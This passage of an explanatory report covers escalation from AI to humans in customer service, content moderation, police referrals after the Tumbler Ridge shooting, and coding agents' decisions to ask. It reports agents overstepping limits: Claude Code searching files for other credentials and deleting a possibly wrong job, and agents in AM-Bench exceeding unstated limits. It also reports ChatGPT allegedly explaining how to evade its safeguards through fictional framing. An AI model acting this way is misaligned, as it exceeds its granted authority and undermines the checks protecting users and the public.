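This group matters more than the emotional one because it is four times as large. Multiplying each group's fall in ratings by its share of chats suggests that about two-thirds of the total fall came from chats that no worker took over, and about a fifth from emotional escalations. Handling emotional escalations better would have reduced the fall, but most of it would have remained.

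### Why late rescues may fail

Part of the paper's explanation for the emotional escalations is that they tended to come late in the chat, when the customer was already upset. Technical escalations and those that workers started came much earlier. By the time the software detected frustration, the customer might have gone through several useless exchanges.

Workers seem to have tried less hard after an emotional escalation. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about 10 after the other types. A language model classified them as taking the initiative in 44% of these chats, compared with 57% or 58% of the others. They also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions, although they showed just as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest this is learned helplessness, which means giving up because effort seems pointless. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With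 Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, says workers know how hard it is to turn such an experience around.

That is plausible, but the difference in effort is only about one message per chat. An angry customer may also leave sooner, which gives the worker less chance to write. The paper also cites workers' smaller share of the exchanges as a sign of low effort. They accounted for 43% of exchanges in these chats, compared with 65% after technical escalations. But they took part in almost as many exchanges (5.1 compared with 5.5), and their share was smaller mainly because the AI had already talked to the customer for longer.

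Workers seem to do better when they step in early. When they took over before the software prompted them, ratings fell by 0.524 points instead of 0.928, and repeat contacts fell by 3.2 points, although this could be due to chance. But workers chose which chats to take over and may have picked the ones they knew how to fix. They also couldn't watch everything, since they had about three chats open at a time.

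Alibaba could test the effect of timing directly by randomly varying how much frustration the software has to detect before it escalates. A lower threshold would get frustrated customers to a person sooner, but it would also send workers more customers the AI could have helped.

Another option is to have some workers only supervise the AI. They might notice trouble earlier, but they would spend their days with customers the AI had annoyed, and might gradually lose the skills they use in ordinary chats. Lu suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for people in this role. The experiment didn't test such a team, and an advantage of the existing arrangement was that workers got better ratings on their other chats.

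### The first reply after a failed chatbot

A human agent who replies very quickly after a handoff can make things worse. In *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (2026), Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas studied 138 customer service agents who received AI-suggested replies. The company gave agents access on different dates, in an order unrelated to their experience or speed. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, agents with the suggestions replied 22% faster and wrote messages that scored higher for empathy.

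Many customers had already tried a chatbot. If it had failed and the agent then answered very quickly, customers suspected they were still talking to a machine. Slower replies improved their mood. The agents may have sensed this, because they used slightly fewer of the AI's suggestions when the chatbot had just failed to understand the customer.

Making customers wait so that the agent seems human is an odd remedy. An agent might get the same benefit by giving their name and mentioning something the customer had told the chatbot, but the experiment didn't test this. Its data are also from December 2020 to November 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Customers today have seen software write fluent messages instantly, so a fast, polished reply may make them even more likely to suspect that the agent isn't human.

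The suggestions barely improved the mood of customers who were complaining about the same problem again, because the cause was often something the agent couldn't fix, such as repeated delivery failures. Escalating such a customer to someone who can do no more than the chatbot only adds another conversation.

Alibaba had also tried keeping a person in the conversation from the start. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier system there that helped workers with after-sales requests. According to the Tuck School of Business, the AI drafted a summary of the problem and a proposed solution, and the worker could send both to the customer. This avoids a late handoff but requires a worker for every chat.

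### Do results from 2024 still apply?

The finding that workers had to take over 65% of chats is probably out of date, because Alibaba's AI dates from May 2024 and current models are far more capable. T-Tech's newer agent, described earlier, closed most of its conversations without a person. But T-Tech compared its agent with a scripted bot, which is an easier test than Alibaba's comparison with people.

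The results on angry customers may hold for longer, because they depend on how customers and workers behave after a failure. A better AI should cause fewer failures and detect frustration sooner. But the cases it still can't solve may be unusually hard, and a customer who has spent ten minutes with a fluent but unhelpful AI may be no easier to win back. Lu also believes the systems are improving, but says they are still far from fully automating customer service.

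### Avoiding the gatekeeper

Some customers try to skip the chatbot, even when it would probably save them time. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, surveyed 400 people about a recent customer service experience. More than three-quarters of chatbot users waited less than a minute, compared with a third or fewer of those who contacted a live agent. But chatbots solved only 34% to 42% of problems, while live agents solved 79% to 87%.

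Online experiments then turned this trade-off into a choice between two routes. On one, the participant waits in a queue for a live agent, who always solves the problem. On the other, a chatbot answers immediately but may fail, after which the participant has to queue for the agent anyway. The chatbot is faster on average when:

time with chatbot < chance of success × (time in queue + time with agent)

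If each stage takes 20 seconds and the chatbot succeeds half the time, both routes take 40 seconds on average. At a 75% success rate, the chatbot route takes 30 seconds. Each participant made 33 choices with different times and success rates, and then had to wait through three of them, so a careless choice could lengthen their wait.

Kagan and colleagues removed possible reasons one by one to find out what people disliked. In the simplest version, neither route had a label and nothing was random. One route had one wait and one service stage, while the other always had an extra service stage. Someone who cared only about total time would have chosen the two-stage route 5.5 times out of 11 on average. Participants chose it 4.47 times when the stages were short and 4.32 times when they were twice as long, so they accepted a longer total time to avoid a transfer.

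People avoided the two-stage route even more when its first stage might fail. The researchers call this combined dislike of transfers and uncertainty "gatekeeper aversion". Labelling the routes "chatbot" and "live agent" made no detectable difference when the stages were short, but it made people less likely to choose the chatbot when the stages were long.

The label had no effect on its own. In a separate test, 100 people chose between a service that started with a chatbot and one that started with a person. Both had the same times and the same chance of failure, and only 49 people chose the one that started with a person. People may accept a chatbot more readily if it becomes as reliable as a live agent.

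Experiments that rely on labels may understate how much people dislike chatbots in real life. When research assistants played the live agents in real time, participants chose the chatbot 7 percentage points less often than when the agent was only simulated. The experiments also left out much of what makes real service frustrating, such as explaining a problem twice or wondering whether the person can solve it.

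These choices are more rational than the word "aversion" suggests. A customer with ten minutes left of their lunch break may sensibly prefer a certain wait of eight minutes to one that could be either two minutes or twelve. Going straight to a person can also be faster. If a chatbot solves 40% of problems and a live agent takes ten minutes including the queue, trying the chatbot first saves time on average only if the chatbot takes less than four minutes.

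### Getting people to try the chatbot

Kagan and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, showing participants the average total time for each route, raised the share who chose the chatbot by up to 20 percentage points when the stages were long, but had no significant effect when they were short. The second was to have the chatbot admit when it couldn't solve a problem, instead of always suggesting a solution. With short stages, this raised the chatbot's share by 5 to 10 points in the choices where the chatbot was faster, but it didn't help with long stages.

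They modelled a third remedy but did not test it. Customers whom the chatbot had failed would wait less time for an agent. In a moderately busy service, making that wait 10% shorter than other customers' would reduce staffing costs by up to 14.7%, because more people would try the chatbot first. All three remedies together would save up to 19.7%. These estimates assume that customers with real problems would respond like participants who were waiting a minute or two for a payment. The design that Oshrat and colleagues tested goes further, because customers keep their place in the queue while they talk to the chatbot.

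A later version of the research, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, adds that a company that ignores this aversion can choose the wrong technology and staffing levels. For example, it might cut staff because its chatbot can solve half of all requests, then find that many customers never try the chatbot. The risk is greater where customers have a right to a person on request, as they soon will under California's AB 1609. Some of those requests will be unnecessary, although a customer who has had bad experiences with chatbots can't easily know that this one could have helped.

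Bad experiences seem to put people off chatbots. Gartner (2026), a business research company, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026. While 49% said they would have been willing to use a chatbot if the company had offered one, only 7% had used one in their most recent contact with customer service. Only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. These answers are about intentions, and people may be more forgiving when the alternative is a long queue. But if even half of those who say they would avoid chatbots do so, failed chats will also lead to more calls later.

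Gartner advises companies to start with a few kinds of problem that the chatbot reliably solves, and to add others only once it performs well. This advice fits the experiments, in which a higher success rate made people more willing to use the chatbot. Starting with a few problems also means fewer handoffs begin with an annoyed customer.

### Companies that brought people back

Some companies that automated customer service have since hired people again. The best-known example is Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later. It had said that chatbots were handling two-thirds of its customer service conversations, and its total workforce shrank from 3,800 to 2,000, according to Gizmodo. In 2025, it began recruiting people for customer service again. Bussewitz (2026) reports in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian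 Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had relied too heavily on a chatbot to cut costs.

Klarna kept its chatbot. Mousico's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* quotes a statement in which the company called the change "not a step back from automation" and said it was combining AI with human support. Siemiatkowski also said customers should know there will always be a person if they want one. The main changes were therefore to the escalation policy and the number of staff supporting it.

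Bussewitz notes that it is hard to know how common such reversals are. According to EMARKETER's *AI rehiring trend reinforces the value of human oversight for brands*, 32% of US hiring managers have cut a role mainly because of AI and later hired someone for the same or a similar one. A manager who cut 50 jobs and refilled one would count, so the figure isn't the share of AI-related cuts that companies have reversed. It also isn't specific to customer service.

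In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that blamed AI for job cuts would rehire people for similar work by 2027, under different job titles. It also said that wider economic conditions had influenced most of the recent cuts. If so, an improving economy could explain some of the rehiring, even where the AI worked well. Press coverage probably exaggerates the trend, since a company whose chatbot works as planned has no reversal to report.

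Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI bot for simple requests, then withdrew the cuts within weeks as calls increased, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. Some of the extra calls may have come from customers whose problems the bot hadn't solved, but calls to a bank also rise for other reasons. The bank could check how many callers had already taken the same problem to the bot.

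## What should automated moderation pass to human reviewers, or to the police?

Large online platforms receive far more posts than people can check, so software has to choose which ones reviewers see. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. If each reviewer checked 4,000 posts a month, together they would see one post in every 1,000.

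Platforms usually score each post with a classifier, a model that estimates how harmful the post is likely to be. They remove posts that score above an upper cut-off, leave up those below a lower one and send the rest to reviewers. Reviewers get the borderline posts because that is where they are most likely to change the outcome.

### How the cut-offs set the workload

Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day and its scores are well calibrated.

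| Chance that the post breaks the rules | Posts a day | Posts that break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 950,000 | 4,750 |
| 5–20% | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| 20–80% | 14,000 | 6,100 |
| 80–95% | 3,000 | 2,700 |
| Over 95% | 3,000 | 2,970 |

With cut-offs at 20% and 80%, reviewers get 14,000 posts a day, which takes 70 people reviewing 200 posts each. The software leaves up 7,750 posts that break the rules and removes 330 that don't.

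Moving the lower cut-off to 5% would catch another 3,000 bad posts, but it would add 30,000 reviews and require 150 more reviewers. Moving the upper cut-off to 95% would save 300 legitimate posts, but it would add 3,000 reviews and require 15 more reviewers. Either change would take ten extra reviews to correct one mistake. The lower cut-off affects the workload much more because many more posts have low scores. Going below 5% would be even less efficient, since reviewers would have to read 200 posts to find each bad one.

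### Which posts are worth a reviewer's time

Borderline posts aren't always the best ones to review. In Lykouris and Weng's model, each post's harm is a number, negative if the post does good, and the software has information only about what posts of each type are usually like. Suppose posts of one type are equally likely to do one unit of harm or one unit of good. Their average harm is zero, so they are as borderline as possible, and the average loss is 0.5 units per post whether the software keeps or removes them.

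Posts of another type have a 20% chance of doing 10 units of harm and an 80% chance of doing one unit of good. They do 1.2 units of net harm on average, so the software removes them all, which loses 0.8 units of good per post. Reviewing this second type prevents more loss, although its average is further from the borderline.

Fixed cut-offs also ignore how busy the reviewers are. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post for review when:

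weight × expected loss per period × periods in view ≥ similar posts already waiting

The expected loss is the harm expected from leaving the post to the software, and the weight sets how much that harm counts relative to the queue. As the queue grows, a post must have more at stake to join it. The software immediately removes a queued post or leaves it up, and a reviewer can reverse that decision later. But the review achieves nothing if it comes after people have stopped looking at the post.

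Lykouris and Weng prove a limit on this rule's extra loss compared with an idealised benchmark that has the same reviewers. If posts stay in view for 100 times as long, that limit grows tenfold, while the extra loss from relying only on software, or from sending everything to people, can grow a hundredfold.

### Posts the classifier never learns about

Reviewers' decisions also train the classifier, so it learns only from the posts they see. This is the selective labels problem again, and Lykouris and Weng show how severe it can be with an example of text posts and videos. Half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful. A video stays in view for only 1/96 as long as a text post, and videos start to arrive only after many text posts are waiting for review.

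The system in the example favors unfamiliar types of content by assuming that reviewing them would be as valuable as the data allow. Even so, the text posts always have more at stake, so reviewers almost certainly never see a video. Without any data on videos, the classifier keeps estimating their harm at zero and leaves them all up.

The paper's solution is a second queue that takes priority over the first. It holds only one post at a time, and it accepts a post only if the software can't yet tell whether posts of that type are harmful or harmless on average. Under the paper's formula, the maximum number of these extra reviews rises by only half when the system runs for a billion periods instead of a million.

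The extra reviews stop once a type of post has enough labels. This is safe in the model, where a type never becomes more or less harmful. On a real platform, an innocent phrase can become a code word for drugs within weeks, so reviewers also need to check a random sample of the posts that the classifier is sure about. The model also assumes that reviewers are always right, so it overstates the value of every review.

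### Letting users object

Platforms can also find mistakes through complaints. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires all but the smallest platforms to give users at least six months to challenge a moderation decision, free of charge. This covers posts wrongly left up as well as those wrongly removed, because someone who reported a post can complain if the platform doesn't remove it.

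Article 20(6) of the Act bars platforms from deciding these complaints solely by automated means and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. The article doesn't require a person to make the original decision, so a platform can let software remove millions of posts and have people review only the removals that users contest. The word "solely" could also allow software to recommend an outcome that a member of staff approves with a click.

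The Act makes platforms publish how many complaints they receive and how often they reverse a decision, but these figures are easy to misread. Suppose software removes a million posts, users complain about 50,000 of them, and staff restore 15,000. The platform has reversed 30% of the decisions that users challenged but only 1.5% of all its removals. The true error rate is probably between the two, since people with good grounds are more likely to complain but many never do.

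In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that its automated systems would keep searching for serious violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud, but that it would rely on users to report less serious ones. It also raised the level of confidence required before its systems remove a post. Meta thought that one or two in ten of its recent removals might have been mistakes, so the change should have restored many legitimate posts. But it depends on people reporting the harmful posts they see, and members of a private group who enjoy abusing an outsider have little reason to do so.

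### Reports that police can't use

Over-escalation is a serious problem in reporting child sexual abuse. US law requires platforms to report apparent abuse images they know about to a national clearinghouse, which passes the reports to police. Hughes and Dinzeo (2026) report in *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* that New Mexico officials described many of Meta's tips as "trash". Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, blamed the federal reporting law for the company's over-reporting.

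Both sides had an interest in the case, and "many" isn't a rate, but Sinha's explanation fits the incentives. The law allows a fine of up to $850,000 the first time a very large platform knowingly fails to report, but sets no fine for a useless report. By the earlier formula for rare dangers, Meta's best threshold for reporting is close to zero, because a false alarm costs it almost nothing and a miss could cost it a lot. Useless reports take up investigators' time and delay children's cases.

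A company that must report a doubtful image can still have an employee look at it first and mark how urgent it seems. This review can also affect whether the police need a warrant to open the image. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that investigators had needed a warrant to open images that Google had reported automatically without an employee viewing them. In the western states that the court covers, police may therefore need a warrant before anyone knows whether an automatically reported case is serious.

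### Danger in a private conversation

Usually no one else sees a chatbot conversation and could report it, so a platform has to detect danger itself. The right response also depends on who is in danger.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, deals with danger to users of companion chatbots, which are designed to meet people's social needs. Operators must have and publish a protocol to stop their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. Users who suffer harm from a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

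The law doesn't require a person at the company to read the conversation or contact anybody. It relies on the software to recognise the danger, but the crisis banner in ChatGPT Health appeared inconsistently in tests. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A low figure could mean that few users were in danger or that the software missed most of those who were.

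OpenAI's policy for ChatGPT goes further when a user may harm somebody else. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this route:

1. Automated tools, including classifiers and blocklists, flag a conversation or an account.
2. A trained reviewer reads it in context and may dismiss it, ban the user or send the case for closer review.
3. Cases that suggest serious real-world harm get an in-depth investigation, which uses structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
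4. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

OpenAI may also alert parents who have linked their account to their teenager's, if its software and reviewers detect signs that the teenager is in acute distress. Parents receive only the information they need to keep the teenager safe, not the conversation. In April, the company was planning a similar feature that would let adults name a trusted contact in advance.

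Each step in this route can act only on the cases the previous step passes on, so the misses add up. If the automated tools, the reviewers and the investigators each pass on 80% of the dangerous cases they receive, the police will hear about only 51% of all dangerous cases. OpenAI gives no figures for how many cases pass each step.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. After a human review, OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. The attack also wounded 27 people, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

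OpenAI's vice-president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers had considered referring the account to the police, but from what they could see in June, OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that staff debated at the time whether to contact Canadian police. A lawsuit on behalf of a 12-year-old who survived the shooting with severe injuries alleges that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", that a safety team urged managers to notify the authorities, and that the company's leaders chose to deactivate the account instead (Michigan Public, 2026).

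No court has decided whether that is true. A better classifier wouldn't have helped either way, but the answer affects what other companies should learn. If OpenAI simply applied its written policy, the threshold was the problem. If the lawsuit is right, the software and the reviewers both escalated the case correctly, and the failure came at the last step, among executives.

The ban achieved little because Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning banned users found only after her name became public. A ban is also a poor substitute for escalation, because it ends the conversation that worried the reviewers without alerting anyone who could visit the person, speak to their family or check for weapons.

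### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's criteria now cover users who may be about to commit violence but don't mention a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that, under these criteria, the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and regular reviews of the thresholds in the automated tools.

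According to the letter, OpenAI had started refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". That suggests the work began before the attack, although the letter doesn't date each change. If the looser criteria were already in use by February, nobody had applied them to the old case. A company that lowers its threshold should therefore review the cases it closed under the old one. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon asked for this in March, when he told OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year.

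Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police, but the company is contesting the lawsuits. Victims' families had already filed seven when students and staff who were at the school filed another 30 in September, according to Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*. British Columbia has also sued, and all the cases are in federal court in northern California. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that the company wants the victims' cases heard in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental health care, gun rules and schools.

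On 3 December, the judge ordered that Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT logs be released on 8 December, with narrow redactions and without the conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs should make it easier to judge how clear the warning signs were. OpenAI is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about its policies and its dealings with the shooter, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

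### Should the threshold be lower?

The word "imminent" is the weakest part of the old test. Nearly eight months passed between the ban and the attack, so a reviewer in June could have believed the user was dangerous and still concluded that no attack was imminent. A person who plans violence over months may never write a message that meets such a test, or may not write one until the morning of the attack.

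Some critics think companies shouldn't set the reporting threshold themselves. The Government of British Columbia (2026) wants clear reporting thresholds for all AI companies across Canada. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that cases like Tumbler Ridge show the risks of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats (*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). A legal duty would make it harder for executives to overrule their reviewers. But experience with child abuse reports suggests that if the law punishes only failure to report, companies would protect themselves by reporting nearly everything.

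The number of false reports could be very large, because many people write about violence and very few commit it. Suppose that reviewers confirm 10,000 accounts with worrying content in a year, and that ten of these users will go on to attack someone. A strict threshold would refer 200 accounts to the police, including four of the ten attackers, and a looser one would refer 5,000, including nine. With the looser threshold, the police would have to look into 960 extra people for each additional attacker. If they could stop only one attack in four, that would be 3,840 extra people for each additional attack prevented.

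Eight deaths might justify even that, if looking into someone meant discreetly checking whether they own a gun. It would be harder to justify if it meant sending armed officers to the door of a teenager who writes horror stories or a person in a mental health crisis. The right threshold therefore depends partly on what the police do with a report. An AI company doesn't control that, but it can include the full conversation and the reviewer's reasons, which would help officers choose a proportionate response.

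Privacy is the other main objection to a lower threshold. Automated tools scan everyone's conversations whatever the threshold, but a lower one means that employees and police read more of them. Al-Sibai, a journalist at Futurism, reported that many users were angry when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might refer threats to the police. Their anger doesn't show that people confide less in chatbots as a result. If they do, a lower threshold could make things worse, because a chatbot can't calm someone who hides violent thoughts from it, and reviewers have nothing to flag.

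Some users already know how to avoid detection. The Canadian Press cites a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. Lowering the threshold for calling the police doesn't help with conversations that the software misclassifies as fiction. Flagging more fiction would catch some of these conversations, but it would also flag many novelists.

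OpenAI has options between banning a user and calling the police. It could watch more closely for new accounts from people it has banned for violence, or have a second team review cases that fall just short of the threshold. It could also alert parents or trusted contacts, but Van Rootselaar killed two members of her family, and an alert could be dangerous if the person who gets it is the intended victim.

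Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that AI companies should be more open about their decisions instead of reporting more users. Openness would also help to set the threshold for reporting users to the police. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, OpenAI can't tell whether they prevented one or frightened a harmless person. It would need the police to report whether they found a weapon, a plan or nothing. With those results and the number of referrals, outsiders could estimate how many false reports are made for each real threat found.

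## When should an AI agent stop work and ask?

An AI agent doing delegated work can mistakenly delete files, spend money or email a customer, whereas a chatbot's mistakes are mostly wrong statements that a careful reader can ignore. Some of the agent's actions can't be undone. But stopping to ask can hold up the job for hours if the person who assigned it is away.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from incidents with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. One user asked it to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although that job could have been someone else's. In another case, the agent hit a login error and began searching files for other credentials.

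The agent cancelling a job didn't have enough information to identify which job the user meant. The agent looking for credentials lacked authority, since finding a password doesn't give an agent permission to use it. An agent may also need to stop when it has evidence that something is wrong, such as a test showing that the program it is building would harm people.

Each problem needs a different response. An agent can sometimes find missing information by itself, but it can't grant itself permission, and a warning helps only if someone acts on it. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents, makes a similar distinction. Some of its tasks leave out details, some need the user's confirmation, and others are impossible as stated, such as forwarding an email to an address that doesn't exist.

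### How often agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used 500,000 completed turns to examine why Claude Code stops work. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent next stops.

| Common reasons for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
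| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

These reasons don't include a warning that something has gone wrong, although the list isn't exhaustive. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest. It also asked more often than people interrupted it on those complex tasks. This suggests that the agent has some sense of when a task is hard, but it doesn't show that the agent asks the right questions or asks them at the right time.

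Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have stopped approving every step and instead watch for problems. That is plausible, but they may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

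Watching also works only while somebody is there. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes.

In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. An agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would interrupt about once every 125 actions, if the software could recognise them.

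### Approval fatigue

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for permission much more often than it does now before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. People who see many routine requests can stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue.

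The 97% doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do object when a question seems worth their attention.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for an experiment they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful.

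The threshold formula described earlier treats the person's accuracy as fixed. But with AI agents, unneeded escalations seem to reduce that accuracy, so asking about every harmless command makes the person more likely to approve a dangerous one.

Anthropic has since made an automated check the default for most subscribers. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so adding a tired human reviewer would have helped little.

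The check doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence whether it approves an action. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. The agent hands over to the person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

An early version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes systems.

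Security analysts have a similar problem with alerts about possible attacks. Suppose a company's monitoring software produces 10,000 alerts a day, of which ten come from real attacks. An AI system closes 9,700 and passes on 300, including nine of the ten. About one in 33 of the alerts that analysts read now comes from a real attack, instead of one in 1,000, and they can give each alert more attention. But nobody reads the alert about the tenth attack, which is another example of the selective labels problem.

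### Do agents notice what they don't know?

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask for missing information. They took 300 coding and database tasks that leading models could usually solve and created three to five gaps in each. One question about "quick pit stops" doesn't define "quick", and other tasks contain contradictory instructions.

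Agents usually have to start work before they can see the gaps in a task. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

The agent can ask a simulated person questions, and the person supplies a missing fact only if the question is about one of the gaps. The main score, Ask-F1, combines the share of gaps the agent asks about with the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that asks 50 questions and covers four of five gaps scores only 14.5%.

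Four leading models from early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the information, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for missing information. On coding tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing, while Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes detected that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

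Newer models score much higher. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. These appear to be the shares of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, so a single attempt would succeed less often. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard but averaged about 24% in the original paper, which suggests that the test conditions changed. Comparisons within the leaderboard are therefore safer, and there Claude Fable 5.2 still scores about twice as high as Claude Opus 4.6.

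Asking is still harder for some models than doing the work. Claude Opus 5 scores 57.0% on HiL-Bench, which removes information from its tasks, and 99.4% on another Scale Labs coding benchmark, which doesn't. The benchmarks use different tasks and software, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much harder asking is.

Training can improve this skill. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for each relevant question and penalised it slightly for irrelevant or repeated ones. It then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with coding tasks, and vice versa, although each test used only 30 new tasks. But every HiL-Bench task contains gaps, so the benchmark can't show whether a model trained this way would ask needless questions when its instructions were complete.

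### Missing limits

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) also tested what agents do when nobody has told them what they aren't allowed to do. For each of 48 tasks, they wrote one complete version and six with something vague or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses (the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work), for 20,160 runs in total. The table covers the complete version and the three with something missing.

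| What was missing | Finished the task | Kept within the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits on what the agent may do | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When an agent has no goal, it usually fails to finish, and the user will notice. Missing limits are harder to notice because the agent finishes just as often without them, and its work can look fine even though it has opened files it shouldn't have.

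It is a little unfair to blame an agent for breaking a rule nobody gave it, but the agent could have asked. Huang and colleagues' estimates of how much clarification would help imply that agents asked in only about one in 20 of these runs. A company therefore can't rely on an agent to ask what it is authorized to do, and should state the limits or enforce them in software.

How often agents asked also depended on the harness. Across the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the others. Models have different implicit thresholds for escalating, but a company may be able to change how often its agent asks by changing only the harness.

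### When one person supervises several agents

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value once an agent has done 10% of the work, while clarifying the inputs remains useful until about halfway. Asking anything after the halfway point produced worse results than never asking.

This favours asking early, but a person supervising several agents can't answer them all at once. Wang and colleagues model this problem. Each agent lacks one piece of information, which may or may not be in the company's records. In each period, the agent can search for it or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question, but the person is only sometimes available and answers one question per period.

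Every failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they do, and each search has a 50% chance of finding the answer if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. After five failures, the sixth has about a 2% chance.

When an agent has no other work left, the best policy has two thresholds. One is the number of failed searches after which it should ask. The other is the number after which it should stop searching while it waits for a reply. Searching during the wait is worthwhile when:

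chance of success × (cost of an answer + cost of the expected wait) > cost of a search

In the paper's example, a search costs 0.1, an answer costs 1 and the expected wait costs 2. Another search is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 3.3%, so the agent should stop after five failed searches.

When an agent should ask depends on the cost of interrupting the person. If an interruption costs 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately, keep searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. At a cost of 3, it should ask after one failed search, at 8 after three, and at 60 after six. If it had already asked, it would stop searching after five failures, but before asking, a sixth search is worthwhile because finding the answer would still save the cost of interrupting.

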